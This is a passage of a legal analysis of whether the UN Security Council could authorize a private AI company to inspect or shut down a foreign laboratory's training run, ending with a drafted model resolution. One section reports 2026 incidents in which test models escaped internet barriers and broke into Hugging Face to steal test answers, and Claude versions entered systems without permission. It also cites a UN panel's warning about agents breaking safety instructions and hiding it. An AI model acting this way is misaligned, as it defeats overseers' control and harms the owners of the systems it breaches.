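A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to forbid training runs that have not passed a safety test. State X would then have to stop the laboratory itself. If it did nothing, it would breach an international obligation, and countermeasures require such a breach. Governments could dispute whether State X owed the obligation to other states individually or only to the UN, but the case for countermeasures would be far stronger than when State X had promised nothing.

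Granting a power affects third parties differently from imposing a duty. If the Council orders the laboratory to stop, the laboratory loses a freedom, but nobody gains authority over it. If the Council empowers Company A to enter the laboratory's computers, State X loses its right to keep outsiders out, and a private business gains a public function. The Kosovo opinion concerned demands, so it is good authority that the Council can address private parties directly, but weak authority that it can give them powers.

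The Council could get around this distinction by ordering State X to tolerate the inspection, since State X, as a Member, must carry out the Council's decisions. Company A would then need little authority of its own, much as a surveyor needs little when a court has ordered a landowner to admit the surveyor. The logic is sound, but a court can dismiss or punish its surveyor, and the Council has no comparable power over Company A.

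### Could the Council name Company A?

The argument that the Security Council can authorize a company starts with the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) put on trial in the 1990s. Tadić objected that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, since the Charter doesn't mention one. The ICTY rejected the objection on appeal in October 1995. Its judges read the list of measures in Article 41 as examples, which left the Council free to choose others that did not involve armed force. They concluded that creating the tribunal "falls squarely within the powers of the Security Council under Article 41", a passage reproduced in *Functions and powers* by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor. If the Council can create a court, the argument goes, it can also send a company to inspect computers.

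But the judges were explaining why the UN could act through its own organ. They reasoned that if the UN may act through its Members, it may certainly act directly when it has the means, and that it relies on Members only because it lacks resources. Company A is neither a Member nor an organ, so the reasoning does not apply to it without a further step.

Polackova Van der Ploeg's theory might supply that step. She argues that states give private bodies rights and duties under international law when they regard those bodies as indispensable to the purpose of a particular set of rules. Company A would meet that test if nothing except its AI could stop the training run in time. But the theory explains why states have conferred such rights. Company A would still have to persuade the Council that it was indispensable, and the company itself would be the main source of evidence for that.

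Opponents can point out that the Council has never authorized a company in more than seventy years. How much this proves depends on why it abstained. In *Lotus*, France made a similar argument from how rarely states had prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions at sea, and the judges replied that abstaining creates a legal rule only if states abstain because they feel bound to. There is some evidence that the Council's reluctance is political. Kofi Annan said in a 1998 lecture that he had considered hiring a private firm when the UN needed skilled soldiers to separate fighters from refugees in the Rwandan camps at Goma, but that the world might not be ready to privatize peace. His doubt was about political acceptance rather than legal power. Still, the Council has kept writing "Member States" when it had the chance to name private firms, so a company would be asking for a change in the practice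 that made authorizations lawful in the first place.

The Council could probably name Company A to carry out inspections. Article 41 does not specify who applies its measures, and the Syrian aid resolutions are a precedent, though a milder one. The Council's power to authorize the company to disable a foreign AI project is less certain and depends largely on whether the damage would be temporary. The case for authorizing destruction is weak, because the wording of Articles 42 and 48 suggests that states would carry out the action, and every authorization to use force, including the one for Gaza, has relied on troops that governments supplied.

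A resolution of doubtful legality might still stand in practice. The International Court of Justice has no general power to strike down the Council's decisions, and in *Certain Expenses* it presumed that UN action is valid if it appropriately serves one of the UN's purposes. The main danger to Company A would be that some governments considered the resolution invalid and refused to cooperate, or that their courts declined to treat it as a defense.

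### How much the Council can hand over

An authorized state decides how much force to use, when, and against what. Because the Charter gives those decisions to the Council, some scholars describe authorization as a delegation of its powers and ask what limits apply to that delegation.

Danesh Sarooshi's *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999) is the fullest treatment of how the Council may delegate its Chapter VII powers. Sarooshi argues that the Council may delegate these powers but must keep overall authority and control. It must state a clear objective, supervise the operation, require reports and remain able to change or withdraw the authority. It cannot delegate an unrestricted power to determine that a threat to the peace exists, because Article 39 reserves that judgment to the Council. Sarooshi considers delegation to the Secretary-General, UN bodies,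 Member States and regional organizations, but not to companies.

In *Is the Authorization Authorized?* (2000), Niels Blokker accepts that the Council can authorize coalitions but worries about authorizations without clear limits. Many governments thought Resolution 678 gave the coalition against Iraq too much freedom. Blokker describes how later resolutions tightened the Council's control with narrower tasks, time limits and regular reports. The Gaza resolution keeps the form of these controls, with an expiry date of December 31, 2027 and a written report every six months.

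The European Court of Human Rights applied similar criteria in a 2007 case about the NATO-led force in Kosovo. To decide whether the Council had kept ultimate control, the judges asked whether it had delegated explicitly and in advance, whether the resolution defined the objectives, roles and means precisely enough, and whether the force's leaders had to report back. They also noted that Chapter VII allowed the Council to delegate to Member States and relevant international organizations.

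These tests rule out the mandate Company A would probably prefer, an authorization "to prevent dangerous AI projects". Under that mandate, the company would decide which projects threatened the peace, which would break Sarooshi's rule about Article 39. The Council itself would have to identify the laboratory or give an independent body precise criteria for doing so, as it did with Libya's chemical weapons. It would also have to specify the act it was authorizing, set an end date and say who could stop the operation.

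Supervision would be the weak point of even a carefully drafted resolution. If the United States exceeds its authority, other governments can hold it to the Charter, which it has ratified, but Company A is not a party to the Charter. The Council could attach duties directly to the company's permission, as it has placed duties on rebels, but it has no standing inspectors or courts to enforce them. The obvious remedy is to make a state responsible for the company's conduct. The law of the sea already does this for deep-seabed mining, where a private company can obtain a contract only if a state sponsors it and takes responsibility for ensuring that it follows the rules.

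An equivalent clause might let the Council name Company A on condition that the United States directs its work, reports to the Council and halts the operation on request. Under those conditions, naming the company adds little and creates legal doubt. The Council could instead authorize the United States, or any Member State that notifies the Secretary-General, and let it bring in Company A, provided the resolution allows the use of a private firm.

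## Getting the Security Council to adopt a resolution on an AI project

Suppose the United States asks the Council to authorize states to stop the laboratory's training run, with a clause that lets them use private firms. Company A cannot submit the draft resolution, because only governments can do that, but it can give evidence. The Council's rules of procedure let members invite anyone they consider competent to supply information, and heads of AI companies have already addressed the Council.

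### Nine votes and no veto

American diplomats would circulate a text, bargain over it with the other members and call a vote when they expected to win. Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, need nine votes and can't be vetoed, so the Council can hold a meeting on AI even if a permanent member objects. For other decisions, the nine votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which, read literally, would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. The Council has not counted abstentions as vetoes since the 1940s, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. China and Russia can therefore let a resolution they dislike pass by abstaining, as they did on Libya in 2011 and on Gaza in 2025.

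Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under a paragraph of Article 52 on settlement through regional bodies. The rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on this arrangement at Yalta in February 1945. Enforcement against a great power would have meant another world war, and none of their countries would have joined an organization that could order it.

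If State X were China and the Council treated the matter as a dispute, both China and the United States, as parties, would have to abstain on a Chapter VI resolution recommending talks about the laboratory. China could still veto any order or authorization under Chapter VII. The Chapter VI abstention rule has almost fallen out of use. Argentina, then an elected member, followed it in 1960 by staying out of the vote on Eichmann's abduction. In March 2014, however, Russia voted against a draft on the Crimean referendum that did not invoke Chapter VII, and its vote counted as a veto.

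### What the Council has called a threat to the peace

Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council determine that a "threat to the peace" exists, but the Charter does not define the term. According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), such determinations are political rather than strictly legal, which gives the Council wide latitude. The judges in the Tadić case thought that the Charter's purposes and principles set some outer limit, but no court regularly checks whether the Council has crossed it, so the best guide to what counts as a threat is what the Council has accepted before.

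On September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. The Council's earlier findings of such threats had mostly concerned a particular country or conflict. The resolution also required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge, and it set no end date for these obligations.

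Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, classed the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had just come to light, but no private group had used a nuclear weapon, so the Council was acting to prevent a possible future harm.

In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Because a virus has no hostile intent, this is the best precedent for finding that an AI accident is such a threat. It is less useful in practice because the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help, about 130 states sponsored the text, and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII or authorize anyone to override a government.

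There are also limits to what members will accept. In December 2021, twelve members voted for a draft that would have made the security effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work. Russia vetoed it, arguing that it turned a scientific and economic question into a political one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the World Health Organization helped delay the Council's first resolution until July 2020. By then, more than three months had passed since the disease spread around the world, which is enough time for an AI training run to finish.

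A general finding that AI beyond human control threatens the peace would stretch Article 39 no further than the Ebola finding did. A finding about one laboratory's next training run is much harder because it depends on a prediction. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors, who were also reporting to the Council, had found no stockpiles. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft resolution in March because they lacked the votes and France had threatened a veto. The weapons turned out not to exist. Many governments would remember this if the US government presented evidence against the laboratory that came from Company A.

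Members could ask the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the General Assembly appoints, for a second opinion. But the panel's reports are non-prescriptive and cover only non-military AI, and it has no inspectors and no mandate to rule on individual laboratories.

### Making each state police its own laboratories

Besides requiring states to pass laws, Resolution 1540 forbids them to help "non-State actors" obtain weapons of mass destruction and requires them to control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licensing. It does not give anyone permission to enter another country. A Council committee collects reports on what each state has done. It can ask questions and arrange assistance, but it cannot punish anyone.

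An AI version could ban untested training runs and also require each state to license large runs, track large stocks of chips, secure model weights against theft and report serious incidents. State X's own officials would enforce these rules at the laboratory, so no government would need to deputize Company A. Company A would also need a license for its next training run.

The most serious of the model's three weaknesses here is its definition of "non-State actor", which covers only those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A rule written in these terms would not cover a national laboratory or a private one with a government license, so the drafters would have to regulate the activity regardless of who carries it out. Permanent members with their own AI programs would be much less willing to vote for such a rule.

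The model is also slow. States took years to pass laws under Resolution 1540, and a few have never reported to the committee. Some governments also dispute the Council's right to legislate for the world. Pakistan raised this objection during the 2004 debate, although it voted for the resolution. The objection would be stronger for AI because the Council would have to write the first global rule on training runs, whereas Resolution 1540 built on existing weapons treaties.

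### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China's representative said there that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Members have also met informally, including on AI and hate speech in December 2023 (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)).

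South Korea then held an open debate on September 24, 2025. The American representative told the Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*.

None of these meetings led to a resolution. The closest the Council has come is an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments, which needed the agreement of all fifteen members and is not binding. Security Council Report says that attempts to follow it up with analytical reports from the Secretary-General failed, and attributes the lack of formal results to divisions among states, particularly the permanent members.

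France convened the next formal meeting on September 23, 2026, after a series of accidents that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, models that OpenAI was testing got around barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot writes that France considered the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

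Two days earlier, the UN scientific panel had released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep AI agents under control today. It was most worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the language of the Charter.

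This is the best evidence so far for an Article 39 finding about AI, and it concerns American companies. A government could build a stronger case for Council action against OpenAI or Anthropic than Company A could against a laboratory whose dangerous model does not yet exist.

The speakers at the meeting wanted quite different things:

- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting incidents. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).
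- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what countries promise, and shared tests for loss of control and misuse (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).
- **Yoshua Bengio**, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". He rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them, saying that they could slow down if they chose to (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).
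- **Ed Miliband**, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were right that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
- **Michael Kratsios**, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
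- **China's** ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit, and criticized unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony".
- **Russia's** deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus (Shang and Tan 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

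In these accounts, nobody asked the Council to authorize action against a particular AI project, and neither Altman nor Amodei asked for authority for their own companies. The accounts mention no draft resolution or vote. Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time. At a Council open debate on technological change and conflict on November 24, Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing international peace (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

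### Counting the votes on State X

In December 2026 the ten elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Five of them leave at the end of the month, which will change the states available to supply the nine votes a resolution needs, but the permanent members will keep their vetoes.

Suppose first that State X has no powerful protector. NATO members hold six seats: the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia. If all six supported the American draft, which is far from certain, it would need three more votes from among Bahrain, Colombia, Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework in the 2025 debate, and Liberia's ambassador warned in 2026 against letting hesitation end in catastrophe. Bahrain hosts an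 American naval headquarters. But Somalia's president has warned of "digital colonialism", and a mandate for an American AI company to shut down a poorer country's laboratory would fit that description. Nine votes seem possible for a resolution authorizing an inspection, but doubtful for one authorizing the project's destruction.

China and Russia would also have to abstain or vote yes. Both argue that each state should govern its own AI, but they might accept an exception if UN inspectors confirmed the danger and Company A had no part in the operation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. In return for not vetoing the resolution, China might demand a rule that also applied to American laboratories, but the United States would probably veto that.

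The American government would have its own difficulty, because it would be asking the Council to control an AI project after telling it to stay away from controlling AI. It could answer that stopping one dangerous laboratory is not global governance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the administration still talks to allies about joint responses to certain security threats. An American draft would therefore probably name the laboratory and avoid any general statement about dangerous AI.

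Next, suppose State X is an ally of a permanent member. If that member is the United States, the matter would never reach a vote, because the United States would deal with its ally directly. If State X depends on China or Russia, a veto is likely but not certain. China voted for sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test, because it did not want a nuclear-armed North Korea either. By May 2022 China's relations with the United States had worsened, and China and Russia vetoed further sanctions that the other thirteen members supported. China or Russia might stop protecting a laboratory it saw as a threat, but only if it believed the evidence and trusted that the United States was not simply removing a competitor.

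If State X is a permanent member, it can veto the resolution. The Council has never authorized enforcement against a permanent member.

### Where the advanced projects are

Reuters describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development, and both have vetoes. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Britain, home to Google DeepMind, and France, home to Mistral, also have vetoes. Most other serious projects and big data centers are in countries with close ties to the United States, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

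The Council could therefore act most easily against a laboratory in a country that currently has few advanced AI projects, if any. That might change, because developers could move to such countries to escape regulation, and training a dangerous model may become cheap enough for many countries. Yudkowsky's argument is largely about these later developers, so a resolution against one of them would still serve a purpose. But the company most likely to overtake Company A next year is in a country whose government can veto any authorization.

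### What the General Assembly could do

When the Security Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree, governments can take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted this procedure, known as "Uniting for Peace", in November 1950, during the Korean War. The United States had proposed it because the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council that August and could again block resolutions. The Assembly may consider the matter at once, and any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session within 24 hours.

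The Security Council can call an emergency special session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. In February 2022, after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted to call such a session over Russia's objection. On March 2 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate after every veto, usually within ten working days, at which the vetoing state can explain its vote.

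The Assembly can only recommend measures, however. In the *Certain Expenses* opinion, the International Court of Justice held that coercive action is for the Council alone. "Uniting for Peace" lets the Assembly recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not in response to a threat to the peace. Even on the American account, an unfinished training run is only a threat. Some lawyers think that an Assembly recommendation can make force lawful, but that argument would not help Company A, because the resolution does not provide for recommending force against a threat.

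The Assembly could more realistically recommend an embargo. In May 1951, after finding that China had committed aggression in Korea, it recommended that states stop sending China arms, petroleum and materials for atomic energy. It could likewise recommend that no state sell the laboratory chips or rent it computers, and it could ask State X to admit inspectors. Governments are already free to refuse those sales, but a recommendation from two-thirds of the voting members, the majority that such questions require, would make it easier for a reluctant supplier to join the embargo. It would also make it harder for State X to dismiss the embargo as an American attempt to protect an American company.

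## Writing and reading a mandate that reaches a company

If the Security Council adopted a resolution against the laboratory in State X, it would almost certainly address the resolution to governments, so Company A would also need a contract. The Council would authorize the United States to act, and the US government would then deputize Company A. Anyone judging the mandate has to read the resolution and the contract together, because the contract can narrow the Council's permission but cannot widen it. If the resolution allows the United States to suspend a training run and the contract requires Company A to destroy the machines, destroying them breaches international law regardless of American law.

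### What the Council and the state can pass on

Unlike a coalition, the Council can let the United States act inside State X without that state's consent, provided the Council keeps overall control. But the Council's permission does little for Company A under American law. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out the Council's non-military measures by restricting trade and communications with a foreign country, but it has no provision on breaking into foreign computers.

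A resolution that authorizes "Member States" to act rarely specifies whether the people acting for them must be soldiers or officials, and governments have treated that choice as theirs. When the Council set up a UN police mission in Bosnia in 1995, the US government hired a contractor, DynCorp, to recruit and employ the American officers. The officers carried no weapons and mostly monitored and advised the local police, so the example is only modest support for hiring a company to carry out an attack.

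*Privatizing War*, by Cameron and Chetail, begins by asking whether the UN Charter prohibits states from delegating armed self-defense to private companies. Lindsey Cameron, an international lawyer, concludes that a state may not let a private actor decide to use force against another state. Article 51 of the Charter supports this, because it preserves the right of self-defense when a Member is attacked and requires Members to report their actions to the Council, and a company cannot be a Member. Cameron's conclusion would rule out a modern letter of marque against a foreign government, because privateers chose their own targets.

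The Charter does not mention contractors, and a government usually has to answer for the ones it directs, so State X may be owed the same compensation if a company makes the decision. But the Charter's rules on force also exist to make governments weigh the risk of war before anyone strikes, and Company A's managers have neither the duty nor the information to do that.

Under Cameron's conclusion, Company A could still carry out an attack that officials had decided on. Keeping that decision with the officials would be difficult in practice. If Company A supplies the evidence, proposes the timing and runs the AI system that breaks in, an official who signs the approval form has decided very little.

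The conclusion does not directly cover inspection or a brief shutdown, which are probably not uses of force, but other rules support a similar conclusion for them. American procurement rules reserve the direction of intelligence operations for government employees. In 2010 a UN working group on mercenaries proposed a convention that would have barred states from outsourcing any espionage, but governments never adopted it. According to a Council of Europe report, the Montreux Document summarizes states' existing obligations and good practices when they use private military companies, but it covers only armed conflict. The report also relays a concern that such companies may profit from prolonging a conflict. Company A has a similar conflict of interest, because it would profit if its rival failed.

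### What companies have done for the UN

The closest precedent for an inspection by Company A comes from Iraq. In 1995 the Council offered Iraq, then under a trade embargo, a way to sell oil and spend the proceeds on food and medicine. In Resolution 986, the Council told its sanctions committee to monitor the oil sales with the help of "independent inspection agents" appointed by the Secretary-General. The Dutch firm Saybolt measured the oil as it left. The British firm Lloyd's Register, and later the Swiss firm Cotecna, checked the goods that arrived, and the UN paid suppliers after the inspectors confirmed delivery.

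The Council therefore gave private firms a role in enforcing sanctions without naming them. But Iraq had accepted the inspectors in an agreement with the UN, and the inspectors had no power to seize a cargo. They also did not stop the Iraqi government from collecting about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, according to a 2005 inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The inquiry also criticized how the UN had awarded Cotecna its contract. The firm had employed Secretary-General Kofi Annan's son, and the connection damaged confidence in the program, although the inquiry did not find that Annan had influenced the choice. Company A would have a much larger and more obvious stake in the outcome.

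The UN also hires armed guards. Its 2012 guidelines allow this only as a last resort, when the host government, other member states and the UN's own security staff cannot provide adequate protection. The guards defend UN staff, premises and property, and do not pursue anyone.

The private firm that Annan considered for the Rwandan refugee camps would have had a much harder job, separating fighters from refugees. The UN had asked dozens of governments for troops and received almost none, so its refugee agency eventually paid soldiers from Zaire, where the camps were, to keep order. Company A's strongest argument is that nobody else can do the job in time, but the UN chose a government's soldiers even when it faced a real version of that problem with lives at stake.

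### Haiti's two campaigns

Since 2025, a UN-authorized force and a private company have been fighting the same gangs in Haiti under separate arrangements. The company, Vectus Global, started first. It is run by Erik Prince, the founder of the defunct military contractor Blackwater, and was hired by Haiti's government. Its contractors have flown explosive drones for a government task force since March 2025, and Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) puts their number at almost 200. Morland's *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm* (2026) reports a Human Rights Watch estimate that the strikes had killed 1,243 people, including 60 civilians, by January 2026. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* noted in March that the international community had received no information about the task force's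 mandate or composition.

In September 2025 the Council authorized Member States to turn a struggling Kenyan-led mission into a Gang Suppression Force. Twelve members voted in favor and China, Pakistan and Russia abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025)). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793 (2025)* lets participating states take "all necessary measures" to carry out tasks that include operations to "neutralize, isolate, and deter" gangs. It requires them to follow rules of engagement and limits the force to 5,500 soldiers and police and 50 civilians. The Council also asked them to investigate abuses and publish the results. The authorization was for twelve months, and the Council has since extended it to March 31, 2027 (Xinhua, *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026)).

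None of these conditions binds Vectus, because it does not work under the resolution. Haiti's government does not need the Council's permission to hire help to police its own territory, but it must act within its own law and its human rights obligations.

Keeping the two operations apart has been difficult. In July 2026 the force said that it coordinated only with Haiti's police and army. The same month an American colonel, Justin Gorkowski, told Congress that informal coordination with Vectus and the task force already existed "at all levels of command", and that a task force officer would join the joint operations center. The force's spokesperson has since told Il Post that the force uses drones only for reconnaissance. US senators had already warned, in a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), that people could easily confuse Vectus's activities with the force's, which would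 undermine the force's legitimacy.

Even with regular soldiers, it has been unclear whom a mandate covers. El Salvador sent troops to Haiti in late October. A UN spokesperson said that about 200 Salvadoran personnel came under the Gang Suppression Force's mandate, while Amnesty International said that most of the recent arrivals did not (EconoTimes' *U.N. Says About 200 Salvadoran Personnel in Haiti Fall Under GSF Mandate* (2026)).

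Haiti offers some support for using a company. The Kenyan-led mission reached only about 40 percent of its planned 2,500 troops, while Vectus got to work quickly. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) quotes a UN assessment from September that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital. But it also reports that the main road north, which Prince had hoped to help free within a year, was still full of gang checkpoints after eighteen months.

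Company A could copy Vectus's arrangement only if State X hired it. If State X is a willing ally, that might work well, and a Council resolution would be unnecessary. If State X objects, only a Council resolution could let the United States send Company A in, and the resolution's conditions would need to apply to the company as well.

### How governments and companies stretch a mandate

In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that the rules for interpreting treaties can guide the reading of a Council resolution. It added that a reader may also need to consider what members said when they adopted the resolution, the Council's other resolutions on the subject, and how the UN and the affected states behaved afterwards. Governments can therefore draw on many sources when they argue over what a resolution means.

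Britain and the United States argued that a 1990 Security Council resolution authorized their 2003 invasion of Iraq. Resolution 678 had authorized force to free Kuwait, but also to "restore international peace and security in the area", and it had no end date. In April 1991 Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons. In November 2002 Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Britain and the United States argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the 1990 authorization, and that Iraq's continued breach revived it.

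Most international lawyers rejected the argument. The Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, so the Council had to decide whether a breach had ended it. When the Council adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for the use of force. He also said that the resolution did not stop any state from enforcing earlier ones, so both sides could quote his speech. Peter Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, advised the prime minister privately on March 7, 2003, that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later, Goldsmith told Parliament that the existing resolutions were enough.

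A mandate against the laboratory could go wrong in the same way. If the Council authorized the United States to stop one training run in 2027, an American official in 2031 might claim that a new run had revived the permission.

In 2011, Resolution 1973 let states take all necessary measures to protect civilians in Libya from attack. A coalition led by France, the United States and Britain stopped Muammar Gaddafi's forces from advancing on Benghazi. NATO took command of the whole operation on March 31, and by summer it was bombing in support of the rebels trying to overthrow Gaddafi. Its members argued that civilians would be in danger as long as Gaddafi held power. Russia, China and South Africa answered that the Council had never authorized a change of government.

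Neither reading is absurd, because the resolution stated an aim and let states choose the means. The authorization also had no end date, and the Council could end it only by adopting another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore could not stop a campaign they had allowed to begin. The American lawyer David Caron had described this problem in 1993 and called it the "reverse veto". The Council ended the authorization in late October, a week after the rebels killed Gaddafi. When Russia vetoed a draft on Syria that same month, its ambassador cited Libya as a reason.

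After soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in 1997, the UN Security Council required all states to stop arms from reaching the country. Sandline International, a British military company, agreed to help Kabbah return to power and shipped Bulgarian weapons to Sierra Leone in February 1998. British customs officers investigated it for breaking the embargo. Sandline replied that Peter Penfold, the British high commissioner, and Foreign Office officials had known about the plan and approved it.

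A government inquiry led by Thomas Legg found that no minister had approved the shipment and that Penfold had given the plan a degree of approval without authority. British officials had added to the confusion by often describing the embargo as one against the junta, although its wording covered all of Sierra Leone. Sandline may well have believed that it had permission. Company A could make the same mistake if an enthusiastic official told its managers over the phone that Washington wanted the laboratory stopped.

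### A model clause

The following text would authorize Company A's second and third options, inspection and disabling. It leaves out destruction, for which the legal case is much weaker.

> *The Security Council,*
>
> *Determining* that the training run planned or under way at the facility described in the annex ("the Facility") constitutes a threat to international peace and security,
>
> *Acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations,
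>
> 1\. *Authorizes* the United States of America to enter the Facility's computers remotely to inspect the training run, under the observation of an Inspector whom the Secretary-General shall appoint;
>
> 2\. *Authorizes* the United States to suspend the training run if the Inspector certifies in writing that it exceeds the limits in the annex and State X does not stop it within 48 hours of receiving the certificate, and *decides* that the United States may not damage equipment, delete data or interrupt services to others;
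>
> 3\. *Decides* that the United States may use only the contractors that the annex names, that an American official shall approve each operation in writing and direct it throughout, and that no contractor may choose a target, subcontract, or keep or use what it learns;
>
> 4\. *Decides* that this authorization expires after 90 days unless the Council extends it, and that no later breach by State X or the Facility's operator revives it;
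>
> 5\. *Requests* the United States and the Inspector each to report to the Council within 48 hours of every operation.

**Addressee.** The clause names only the United States, as the Council named only Britain in 1966. An open invitation like the one in the Libyan resolution would be dangerous here because it would give every participant a chance to copy the laboratory's model. Naming a single state may lose some votes, and the Inspector is included partly to win them back.

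**Target.** The annex would give the Facility's location and network addresses, and set a limit on the training run that an inspector can measure. The United States could use Company A's evidence to persuade the Council to allow an inspection, but it could not shut anything down until the Inspector agreed. If the laboratory moved its work to another data center, the United States would have to go back to the Council. That would be slow, but a clause covering the laboratory wherever it moved would let American officials, or Company A, pick the next target.

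**Permitted acts.** The clause lists what the United States may do and avoids the phrase "all necessary measures". If the engineers cannot suspend the run without damaging the machines, they have to abandon the attempt. The Council would do better to decide emergency cases itself than to include the exception some drafters would want, because a government in a hurry would rely on that exception first.

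A contractor may act only if the annex names it, which prevents a separate private campaign like the one in Haiti. The contractor also needs written approval from an identified official. This addresses the problem that arose with Sandline, and the August 2026 memorandum already requires such approval for operations against criminal groups. The contractor may not choose targets, in line with Cameron's conclusion.

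The ban on using what the contractor learns is the hardest part to enforce, because engineers cannot forget a rival's methods. The contract could bar participating engineers from working on Company A's own models for a year or two. It would be better for government staff to run Company A's tools themselves, if they can. The contract should also repeat every limit in the resolution, because Company A's managers will be looking at their contract when something goes wrong.

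**End date.** The 90-day limit undoes the reverse veto, because a permanent member that has lost confidence in the operation can end it by blocking an extension. The limit also gives the laboratory a reason to pause and wait, which would be harder to do under a longer one. The wording on revival addresses the argument over Iraq. A later government could still try to argue around that wording, but it would have to explain away a sentence written to prevent exactly that.

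**Reporting.** According to Sievers and Daws, the Council normally asks authorized states to report at set intervals or "as appropriate". Neither would suit an operation that might be over in minutes. The Inspector reports separately because the United States would otherwise be the Council's only source of information about what its own contractor had done.

Even a carefully drafted mandate would warn the laboratory, because the Council votes in public. The laboratory could disconnect its computers from the internet before the inspection started and still train its model offline. The United States would then need State X to admit inspectors, or a second resolution that allowed it to send people or missiles, and the votes for that resolution would be much harder to get.

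## Who answers for what the company does

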